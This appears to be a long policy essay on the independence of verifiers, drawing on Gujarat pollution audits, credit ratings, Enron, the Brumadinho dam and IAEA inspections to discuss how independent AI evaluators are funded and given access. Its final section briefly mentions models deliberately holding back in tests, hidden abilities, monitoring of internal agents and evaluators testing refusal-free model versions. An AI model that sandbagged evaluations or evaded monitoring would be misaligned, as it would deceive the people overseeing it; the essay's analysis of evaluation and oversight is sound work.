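The Board adopted much of the design. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the Board's leaders approved changes in 2012, and a revised scheme dated January 2015 called for random assignment of auditors, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* adds that new software began assigning auditors across the state in March 2015, so that neither officials nor auditors could choose who audited a plant. The plants pay a fixed fee for the audit.

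Neither account mentions an accuracy bonus in the permanent scheme or reports whether the audits have remained accurate without researchers present. Both organisations also have an interest in the experiment's success, because 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, helped pay for it, and the economists belong to the J-PAL research network.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued Environment Audit Rules that require auditors to be assigned to projects at random. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. They leave audit fees to later guidelines. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system will need central or pooled fees so that companies do not pay their auditors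 directly. If the guidelines let companies negotiate fees, a company could still use the fee to pressure an auditor it did not choose.

### Credit ratings and emissions tests

The same pressures appear in markets where much more money is at stake. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay, and the issuer of the debt usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to many collateralised debt obligations, securities backed by bundles of other debts. By mid-2009, 80 per cent of those Standard & Poor's had rated AAA between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade, according to an International Monetary Fund figure that Duflo and colleagues cite.

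That figure does not prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because honest analysts could also have underestimated the risk of a crash. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues describe come closer to isolating the effect of money. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within one agency, the surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades, so people within the agency apparently had a better estimate than the ratings team's. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that issuers pay and an agency that investors pay, and found that the ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

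In 2008 New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that issuers must pay for ratings up front. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee after seeing a disappointing rating. But the issuer still chooses the agency, and can choose a different one for its next bond.

Competition may make verifiers more lenient. Where private garages carry out official vehicle emissions tests, drivers can choose which one to use. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The number of competitors was not random, so other differences between areas may explain part of the pattern. Still, the study suggests that adding verifiers to a market will not make them stricter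 if the people they check can choose among them.

### Who can cut off the money

Every verifier needs money from somewhere, and each source gives someone the power to withdraw it.

| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Client fee | The verified party, by hiring someone else | Rewards leniency and cheap work |
| Pooled levy | Whoever runs the pool, and the contributors if they can leave | Contributors may gain control of the pool |
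| State budget | The legislature or ministry | Competes with other priorities, and the state may favour the industry |
| Philanthropy | The donors | Unpredictable, and donors may have interests of their own |
| Insurer | The insurer, or a client that changes insurer | Limited to losses that the insurer would have to pay |
| Relying party | The customers, investors or others who pay | Others benefit without paying, and payers may prefer good news |

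State funding removes the verifier's commercial motive to please the client, but the High Court created Gujarat's audit scheme because the state's own inspections had failed. According to the 2017 blog post, pollution control is a marginal concern for most Indian state governments, which prioritize growth and jobs. A ministry that wants an industry to expand may not want its verifiers to find many problems, and it can leave them short of staff without interfering in any report.

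Insurers have a direct reason to want the truth, because they pay if a breach leads to an accident. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. The association became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies, which now certify vehicles and medical devices. This worked for boilers partly because an explosion did limited damage and insurers could see many similar cases. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks could be systemic and global, which makes them much harder to insure. They also warn that insurers will have a strong reason to demand good assessments only if the law makes developers liable for harm.

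Reports are easy to share, which can make it hard to get the people who rely on them to pay, though they seem the natural buyers. If one large investor pays for a rating and others learn the result, few of them will want to pay for the next. The payer may not want bad news either. A fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds has some reason to welcome a generous rating, and a clothing brand that needs its order by Christmas may not look hard for reasons to drop the factory making it.

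### Paying for AI evaluation

METR's $71 million in commitments, the largest disclosed sum for independent AI evaluation so far, takes the form of donations. METR charges no fees, so it can't lose any by reporting an unwelcome finding, although it could still lose access. But it depends on donors, who may change their priorities, and a verifier that hopes for another gift has a reason to produce findings that interest them. This could bias it towards alarm as easily as towards leniency.

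Commercial evaluators may lose contracts if they are strict with the developers who hire them. A start-up such as Vals AI can also sell its tests to businesses that use AI models, which would give it income from the parties that rely on the results. But developers are natural customers too, because they have large budgets and need endorsements. Investors can support such a company while it grows, but they eventually expect it to earn a profit. The White House accord and the Illinois audit law both have the developer hire its own auditor, so on their own they leave the most important feature of the client-pays model in place.

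Koivula and Tlaie call the existing funding for AI assessors "brittle and unsustainable" and propose an AI Assessment Fund. Leading developers would contribute a share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05 per cent. On the spending figures they used in 2025, that came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare with the audit fees of large American companies. Two companies at the top of the range would together provide $100 million, more than METR's $71 million. Contributions would rise with spending on AI, so the fund would not have to negotiate a new budget whenever the industry grew.

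The fund would choose and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want to rotate assessors between companies after a set period, give them a protected channel for reporting interference, and penalise companies that retaliate. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, start the fund by bringing the founding members together and supplying the first money.

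### Can industry fund its own critics?

One objection is that a fund started by an industry body merely moves the conflict of interest. No single developer would pay its own assessor, but developers as a group would still prefer lenient ones. They could press for a sympathetic director, narrow the list of approved methods or reduce their contributions after a damaging report. Assessors would have few other sources of work, because one fund would control most of it. A lenient fund might even do more harm than a few lenient assessors, since it would set the standard for everyone.

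One contributor's withdrawal would be more serious for a pool funded by frontier developers than for the one in Gujarat, because there are so few developers. If five developers contributed equally, the withdrawal of one would cut the budget by a fifth. If the 233 plants in Gujarat's reformed group had contributed equally to their pool, the withdrawal of one would have cut it by less than half of 1 per cent.

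The money can still come from the industry. For a permanent scheme, Duflo and colleagues recommended charging the audited plants, on the principle that the polluter pays, and treating failure to pay as an offence in itself. Under such a levy, the plant provides the money but cannot pressure the auditor by threatening to withhold it. The same should hold for AI developers if the law fixes the rate, a public body collects the money, and the developers do not appoint or reappoint the people who choose the assessors. The fund that Koivula and Tlaie describe has an independent administrator but relies on the companies' commitment to contribute, so it would protect assessors better from pressure by an individual client than from a collective decision to stop paying.

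Some government funding is most justified where a developer is most likely to object to the work, such as an investigation after an incident. A levy is also subject to politics, since a legislature can cut the rate or delay appointments. But the legislature has to do this openly, whereas a company can drop an auditor without giving a reason. A mix of funding sources would also help, because a verifier funded by a compulsory levy, some public money and several donors could keep working if it lost any one of them.

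Even if the money came from a different source, most of the Gujarat design would remain to be copied. Assigning verifiers by lottery requires several who are qualified and free to take the work, and the few existing AI evaluators have different specialities. A fund could begin by drawing lots among the two or three competent to do a particular job. The fee would also have to cover the work. If the fee and the hours spent were published together, outsiders could notice when an audit had cost too little to be thorough. In Gujarat, the price of a report already suggested this problem.

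Back-checks may be easier in AI for some kinds of test. Unlike wastewater, a saved checkpoint doesn't change between visits, so a second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on exactly the same model. Judgements about a company's safety culture would be much harder to repeat. Another possibility is to test the verifier with a planted fault, an idea from 2012 work by the economist David Rahman that Duflo and colleagues discuss. A shop owner can test a cashier in this way by secretly adding $20 to the till and seeing whether the cashier reports the surplus. In Gujarat this would have meant encouraging plants to pollute, which the researchers considered impractical. In an AI audit, a fund could have someone plant a harmless fault in a set of logs. If the verifier could not tell it from a real one, this would test its willingness to report a fault as well as its ability to find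 one.

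## Other ties between verifier and verified party

METR doesn't charge AI developers for its evaluations, but it has disclosed other ties to them. It needs their permission to study unreleased models, and it uses their products without paying for all the computing. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR said this gave it an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Paying METR from a compulsory levy would not remove any of these ties.

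### Other business with the same client

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of using off-balance-sheet partnerships to hide debts and losses. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work, so the audit accounted for less than half of Andersen's fees from Enron.

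People at Andersen had doubts about Enron well before it collapsed. In February 2001 a group of partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a partner who advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. That autumn, as federal investigators began looking into Enron, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm was left.

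The staff an organisation sends to a client can depend on that client even when the organisation does not. Koivula and Tlaie conclude that Andersen ignored problems at Enron rather than upset a valuable client. The consulting fees explain only part of this, since Andersen also had a $25 million audit fee to protect. Enron provided less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so by DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms, Andersen had far too much to lose to take such a risk for one client. But the partners in Houston who ran the Enron audit made the day-to-day decisions, and they had built their careers on that client.

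Andersen was also reviewing its own advice. An inquiry by Enron's board found that the firm had billed $5.7 million for advice on partnerships at the centre of the collapse. Its auditors then had to judge transactions that their colleagues had helped design, so an adverse finding would have embarrassed their own firm even if the advice had been free.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling their audit clients most kinds of consulting, including bookkeeping, the design of financial systems and internal audit. The ban removes the extra income and most cases of auditors reviewing their own work. But the client has to pay to hire and brief a second firm, and the auditor still wants to keep the audit itself. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites research from outside accounting that found private inspectors were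 more lenient when they had lucrative opportunities to sell other services.

AI developers have already chosen verifiers with such ties. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases from Accenture and Anthropic did not address the potential conflict. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Goodfire, one of the four assessors OpenAI engaged in November, is to use its software to "debug undesired behavior, and improve alignment" as well as to monitor training. Goodfire would be assessing its own work if it later had to judge how well aligned those models were.

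### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing 272 people, counting two unborn babies. Four months earlier, a Brazilian subsidiary of the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had certified the dam as stable, according to *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights group that campaigns on the case.

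According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*, TÜV SÜD's employees noticed during an inspection that the dam did not reach the necessary stability factors, which compare a dam's strength with the forces acting on it. They then switched to a new and faulty method of calculation and certified the dam. If this account is right, the verifier discovered the breach and failed to report it, so better access would not have helped.

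The alleged reason is commercial pressure. According to news reports from February 2019, one of TÜV SÜD's engineers told Brazilian police that a Vale manager had asked whether the firm was going to sign the declaration or not. The engineer said he took the question as pressure, with the contract at risk. The courts have not yet decided whether that happened and whether it affected the certificate.

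TÜV SÜD denies liability. At a hearing in Munich in 2021, its lawyers argued that drilling and blasting for which Vale was responsible had probably caused the collapse, according to WTOP's *German court hears damages claim over Brazil dam collapse* (2021). Engineering News' *Germany's TÜV Süd 'shirking responsibility' over 2019 Brazil dam burst, court hears* reports that they also told the court that a dam's operator is responsible for its stability. Both arguments concern who caused the collapse, and neither shows that the certificate was sound when TÜV SÜD issued it.

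The legal proceedings continue in Brazil and Germany. In Brazil, criminal hearings against employees of both companies began on 23 February 2026 and will continue into 2027, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). In Munich, about 1,400 claimants are seeking some R$3.2 billion (around €600 million) from TÜV SÜD, according to *Brumadinho case advances in Germany as court hearing scheduled for May* (2026) by Pogust Goodhead, a law firm that represents claimants. The firm's later report, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich* (2026), says that expert evidence and witness testimony are still to come. Munich's public prosecutors have not decided whether to charge anyone, and in May 2026 they expected to finish investigating by early 2027 at the latest. An engineer deciding whether to sign may reasonably worry more about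 losing a contract this year than about a judgment eight years away.

### Auditors who come back

Some ties are not financial. An auditor who returns to the same site every year gets to know the managers and may start to see things their way. The auditor may also keep checking for last year's problems and overlook new ones.

Short and colleagues tested for this in factories that supply international brands. They obtained the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which checks suppliers against codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages, working hours and fire exits. Their sample covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

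The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories could not explain the results. They also adjusted for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems over time. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes it less likely that certain auditors were sent to better factories.

| Feature of the audit | Compared with | Violations recorded |
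|---|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | A team new to the factory | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid | The buyer paid | 8% fewer |
| All-female team | All-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed team | All-male team | 7% more |
| Best-trained member had taken one more training course | One course fewer | 0.14 more per audit |

Teams with longer-serving auditors also recorded more violations, but each additional year added less. Having a team member with a graduate degree made no detectable difference. Auditing experience therefore seems to help teams find violations, although experience of a particular factory seems to make them find fewer there.

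The effects are modest. A returning auditor lowers the expected number of recorded violations from 6.5 to 6.2, about half the effect of having the factory pay. Short and colleagues had no back-checks, so they could not tell how many violations each team missed, or whether returning auditors overlooked problems or chose not to report them. The count also treats every violation alike, so even a small drop could mean that a serious violation, such as a locked fire exit, went unrecorded.

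### Rotation and its costs

Short and colleagues recommend that brands require auditing companies to rotate their staff. California's greenhouse gas rules, which they cite, go further and require companies to change their verification firm every six years. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the lead partner on an audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay. Rotating individuals breaks up friendships and brings in people who will look in different places, but the firm still stands to lose the client's business.

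The study also shows that rotating out a team's best-trained auditor can cancel nearly all of the benefit of rotation. Replacing a returning auditor with a newcomer would add about 0.3 violations to the expected count, but if the change left the team's best-trained member with two fewer courses, that would subtract 0.28. Managers at auditing companies told the researchers that returning auditors also work faster, and therefore more cheaply, because they know the site and its staff.

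Carcello and Nagy (2004) found a similar pattern in financial audits. Fraudulent reporting by American companies was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's relationship with a client, and they found no sign that it became more likely in long relationships. New auditors may not yet understand the business well enough to catch a fraud. But companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, so the study does not prove that changing auditors caused the higher rate of fraud.

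Rotation did not fix Gujarat's old audits either. The rules made an audit firm give up a plant after three years, but each new auditor had the same reason to be lenient as the last.

In AI, a compromise would be to replace an evaluation team one or two people at a time, so that someone always knows the developer's systems. An evaluator who spends the first month learning how a developer trains and monitors its models will find little in that month. Replacing the whole team annually would give the developer a predictable period of weak scrutiny each year.

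### Job moves and shares

An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it. One who has just left a developer may feel loyal to former colleagues, or resentful, and may have to judge their own work. A cooling-off period addresses these problems by making people wait before moving from one role to the other. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

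The AI field has few such rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has published minimum conditions called AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether staff on an evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. By contrast, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

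According to Bak-Coleman, one evaluator on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. He also cites a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o. The researcher later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated the same model. Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding, but a reader would want to know about such ties before deciding how far to trust an evaluation.

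Former employees may also still own shares. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their equity until some time has passed, so an evaluator who wants to remove the conflict may be unable to. METR's founder, Barnes, has written that she sold all her OpenAI equity to minimise real or perceived conflicts. She also disclosed that when she left OpenAI she signed a promise not to disparage the company, though later legal advice suggested it was unlikely to be enforceable. OpenAI said in 2024 that it would not enforce such promises, but a former employee who was unsure of that would have had a reason to keep criticism private.

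Some evaluators and developers have adopted rules about shares. Apollo Research commits in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) to removing anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer. It charges developers a market fee but accepts no payment that depends on the outcome. Anthropic's position in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

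A rule that covers only ties to the evaluated company misses ties to its competitors. Someone with a large stake in one developer could profit from a harsh report on another. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from the assessment because of it. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

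A verifier's donors may also hold shares in the company it verifies. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Anthropic shares linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. His reply addresses the concern about private gain, although a foundation can give away more if its shares rise. Any effect of Anthropic's share price on a METR researcher's judgement would be indirect, and tracing the money does not show that a donor influenced a finding.

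Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, considers the pattern of ties more important than any single one. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He applies a test from METR's own conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. The test is good, but METR's staff have to apply it to themselves.

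Disclosure lets outsiders apply the test, but they may not know how much to discount what they read. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped people guess the value of jars of coins, and some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised failed to correct for it fully. Recusal is stronger because it keeps the conflicted person away from the decision. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology, which Bak-Coleman cites, use partial recusal when they write medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie to a company, including a competitor of the company whose product is under review, may discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

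### Being invited back

Evaluators worried about losing access as well as contracts told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they had to be careful. She asked what they were leaving unsaid to keep both, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Suppose an evaluator expects a damaging report to raise its chance of exclusion next year from 10 to 40 per cent. Publishing would then cut its chance of access by a third, from 90 to 60 per cent, even if it has never charged a fee. A legal right to return would remove that risk, but disclosing the conflict of interest would not.

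Developers currently have a stronger position than their evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of its assessors' teams. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that negotiators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. Such a rule would make an evaluator more dependent on its developer, because it could not keep working with a second one in case it lost the first.

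An evaluator's criticism does not always end its relationship with a developer. METR helped to document the July break-in at Hugging Face, which embarrassed OpenAI, and OpenAI engaged METR again in November. A developer that has publicly promised independent checks would find it awkward to drop the best-known evaluator after a bad report. A little-known evaluation start-up has less protection, because outsiders might never notice if the developer did not ask it back.

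### The researchers' letter

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations. The number of signatories later passed 200. They include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work underlying modern AI, and the chief executives of Transluce and Vals AI.

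The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. At a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or offer them any reward that depends on the findings. The signatories also want evaluators to be protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and to have funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

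Some existing arrangements fall short of this. Accenture would not qualify if its deal to promote Anthropic's tools counts as significant business. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. It said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators while they establish a working relationship. Under that policy, evaluators gain editorial freedom as the company gets to know them, so rotation would keep bringing in evaluators with less freedom to publish.

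The letter sets no cooling-off period and does not expressly forbid evaluators from owning shares. It protects evaluators against retaliation but does not give them a right to be invited back. The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete. Several of them lead organisations that would gain work if companies followed the letter's advice, although its conditions would also restrict those organisations.

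A stricter letter would have faced a shortage of qualified evaluators. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so "their careers have crossed", probably, with those of company staff. Someone who has trained large models knows where a faulty reward or an unmonitored system is likely to be. If every former employee of an AI company had to wait several years before working as an evaluator, the remaining evaluators might be independent but easy to mislead.

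This is a good argument for tolerating past employment, but a weak one for tolerating other ties, because a former engineer who sells shares or ends talks about a new job still knows how training works. Evaluators could therefore ban current financial interests and job negotiations outright, including those involving competitors, while allowing former employees to work under narrower limits. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain OpenAI's systems to the team without having the final say on the team's conclusions, and could take a full part in assessing another company.

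## Access to sites, records and people

A verifier with no money, shares or job at stake can still report only on what it has examined. That depends on what it may see, who decides what it sees on the day, how much notice the verified party gets and how long the verifier may stay. Weakness in one of these conditions can cancel the benefit of the others. For example, an inspector who may enter every room in a factory but must announce the visit a month ahead will mostly learn how the factory looks when its managers expect an inspection.

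The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with these questions since the 1960s. It checks states, which can turn its inspectors away at the border.

### Counting declared material

The agency's early rules tied the number of inspections to the amount of nuclear material. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reprints the system that the agency built up from 1965 to 1968. The system counts material in "effective kilograms", which give more weight to uranium closer to bomb grade. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the effective weight is the actual weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, which is the proportion of isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. A hundred kilograms of uranium therefore counts as 4 effective kilograms at 20 per cent enrichment and 81 at 90 per cent.

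A reactor with no more than 1 effective kilogram received no routine inspections. A reactor with up to 5 could be inspected at most once a year, and the limit then rose in steps to 12 a year. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors had a right of access at all times. For plants that reprocessed used fuel, the threshold for this right was 5. Where inspectors had access at all times, they could arrive without notice if effective safeguards required it. The agency could carry out a special inspection if a state's report gave it reason to, or if something unforeseen called for immediate action.

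These rules were suited to detecting one kind of cheating, in which a state declares a plant and then secretly removes material from it. A later model agreement for members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires each state to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. But in practice, inspectors mainly visited declared sites and compared the material there with the states' own records.

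### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not entered. Their earlier reports were accurate about the material they counted, but the inspectors had little chance of discovering anything else.

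Records proved as important as buildings to the inspectors in Iraq. In September 1991, inspectors in Baghdad found papers describing the country's weapons programme. When the inspectors refused to give the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a car park for four days.

In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, approved the Model Additional Protocol. The IAEA describes the protocol's main aim as assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". A state that adopts the protocol sends the agency a much fuller declaration of its nuclear activities, including its approved plans for the next ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the agency can request access to check that a place contains no undeclared material or activities, or to settle a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete.

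The agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before it inspects a location that the state has not declared. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there, two hours' notice is normally enough, and in exceptional circumstances they can ask for access sooner. The notice goes to the government. American law, in the text published by Counsel Stack, requires the government to pass a written notice to the site's owner or operator as soon as possible, so the people at the site may have most of a day to prepare.

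### Sampling and managed access

A day's notice is long enough to shred papers or drive a lorry away, but not to dismantle a large enrichment plant and remove every trace of it. Inspectors look for these traces through environmental sampling. They wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The isotopes in a uranium particle show how highly enriched the uranium was.

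In 2003 Iran made extensive alterations to a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, before it let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency take samples there. The samples still contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had arrived on equipment bought from abroad, and the agency later concluded that the evidence tended to support this explanation for most of them. Sampling detected the uranium despite the alterations, but inspectors still needed records and interviews to find out where it came from.

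The right to visit any location is limited. The protocol mainly entitles inspectors to take such samples at an undeclared location the agency selects. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring place or by other means.

The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets a state limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help others build weapons. Staff might cover a machine, switch off computer screens, or let inspectors choose only a few rooms at random. But these limits must allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared material or activities, so a state with a secret to protect has to help inspectors answer their question in another way. For example, an inspector can take a wipe sample from the floor beside a covered machine to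 find out whether it has handled uranium, without seeing its design.

### When a state refuses

The IAEA cannot force a state to admit its inspectors. In 1992 its analysts found that samples from North Korea did not fit the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated. The agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board then referred the case to the UN Security Council. The agency's partial access was still useful, because other states could infer from the mismatch in the samples that the declaration was probably false.

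The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in June 2025. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to key facilities since Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites that same month. A year later the Board passed a resolution urging Iran to restore full cooperation. In September 2026 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Board that Iran had supplied no information about any of its declared facilities or material, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

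The four governments proposed a resolution to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council, as the IAEA's Statute requires after such a finding. They said the Board had postponed the report for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. A refusal can thus lead to a long delay, during which the agency's knowledge goes out of date. Outlook India's *The Nuclear Blind Spot Growing Inside Iran* reports that the agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched stockpile, 440.9 kilograms at up to 60 per cent, dates from June 2025. By the early formula, that is up to 159 effective kilograms, about 30 times the amount at which inspectors could once have entered a reprocessing plant at any time. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025.

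Refusing access is evidence of a breach, but the evidence is weaker if innocent parties would often refuse too. Suppose a reader puts the chance of a breach at 20 per cent, and expects 90 per cent of parties with a breach to refuse access but only 30 per cent of those without one. A refusal then raises the estimate to 43 per cent. If 70 per cent of innocent parties would refuse, it rises only to 24 per cent. Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while it faces threats of further attack, a reason an innocent state might also have. The four governments reply that the agency sees no current technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out, though one of the four had taken part in the strikes.

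### Announced and unannounced visits

Factory auditors have much weaker rights than nuclear inspectors. They usually visit with the factory's permission, stay for a day or two and often agree the date in advance. In 2006 BusinessWeek described a Chinese factory, a supplier of pens to Walmart, that had repeatedly failed audits over its pay and overtime. The factory paid a consultant, who advised its managers to prepare convincing false records and to get workers with grievances off the premises on the day of the next audit, which the factory passed. This single case shows that a factory can buy help in passing an announced audit, but not how common the practice is.

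An unannounced visit prevents some of this preparation. Suppose a factory keeps its staff late on 60 of its 300 working days a year, but never when it expects an auditor. Announced visits will never catch it. One unannounced visit on a random day has a 20 per cent chance of catching a late shift, and three have a 49 per cent chance of catching at least one. Honest time records would cover all 300 days, so surprise matters most where auditors cannot trust the records.

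Announcing a visit allows the manager who can explain the payroll to be there with the documents ready. Warning also does little harm to a structural inspection, because a company cannot rebuild a weak wall in a week. It can undermine a check of fire exits, however, because a guard can unlock them in seconds. Auditors can therefore announce document reviews and structural inspections, and keep surprise visits for conditions that managers can change quickly. The back-checks in Gujarat were unannounced because a plant could otherwise have cleaned up for the second measurement.

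Even when an audit is unannounced, managers can coach workers months ahead on what to say about their hours, and they can see which workers an auditor talks to. Workers may also fear that the factory will lose orders if they answer honestly. Auditors can reduce the pressure by choosing the workers themselves and interviewing them alone, away from the factory and without telling managers who took part. They can also ask about details that are hard to rehearse, such as when the worker got home last Tuesday, and compare the answers with production records that nobody prepared for the audit.

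### Kinds of access to an AI developer

The AI equivalent of a declared site is the finished model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internal calculations and lets them train it further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and change the internal calculations in full.

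The company also holds information that no test of the model will reveal. The main kinds of access can be roughly ordered by what each adds.

| Access to | A claim that the verifier can now test |
|---|---|
| Public product | The product refuses to help users make a biological weapon |
| Model without safeguards | The model could not give useful help even if it did not refuse |
| Raw reasoning | The model did not deliberately hold back in the test |
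| Weights and checkpoints | A little further training would not bring out a hidden ability, and an unwanted behaviour began only after a certain stage |
| Training data and code | The developer removed certain dangerous material from the training data |
| Internal-use logs | Monitoring covers every agent that the company runs for its own work |
| Staff and messages | Nobody overruled the safety team in order to meet a release date |

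The public product is a poor guide to a model's abilities because filters and refusals hide them. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast customers can send questions may also prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for reliable statistics. Evaluators can avoid the refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and can ask the developer to switch off the filters too.

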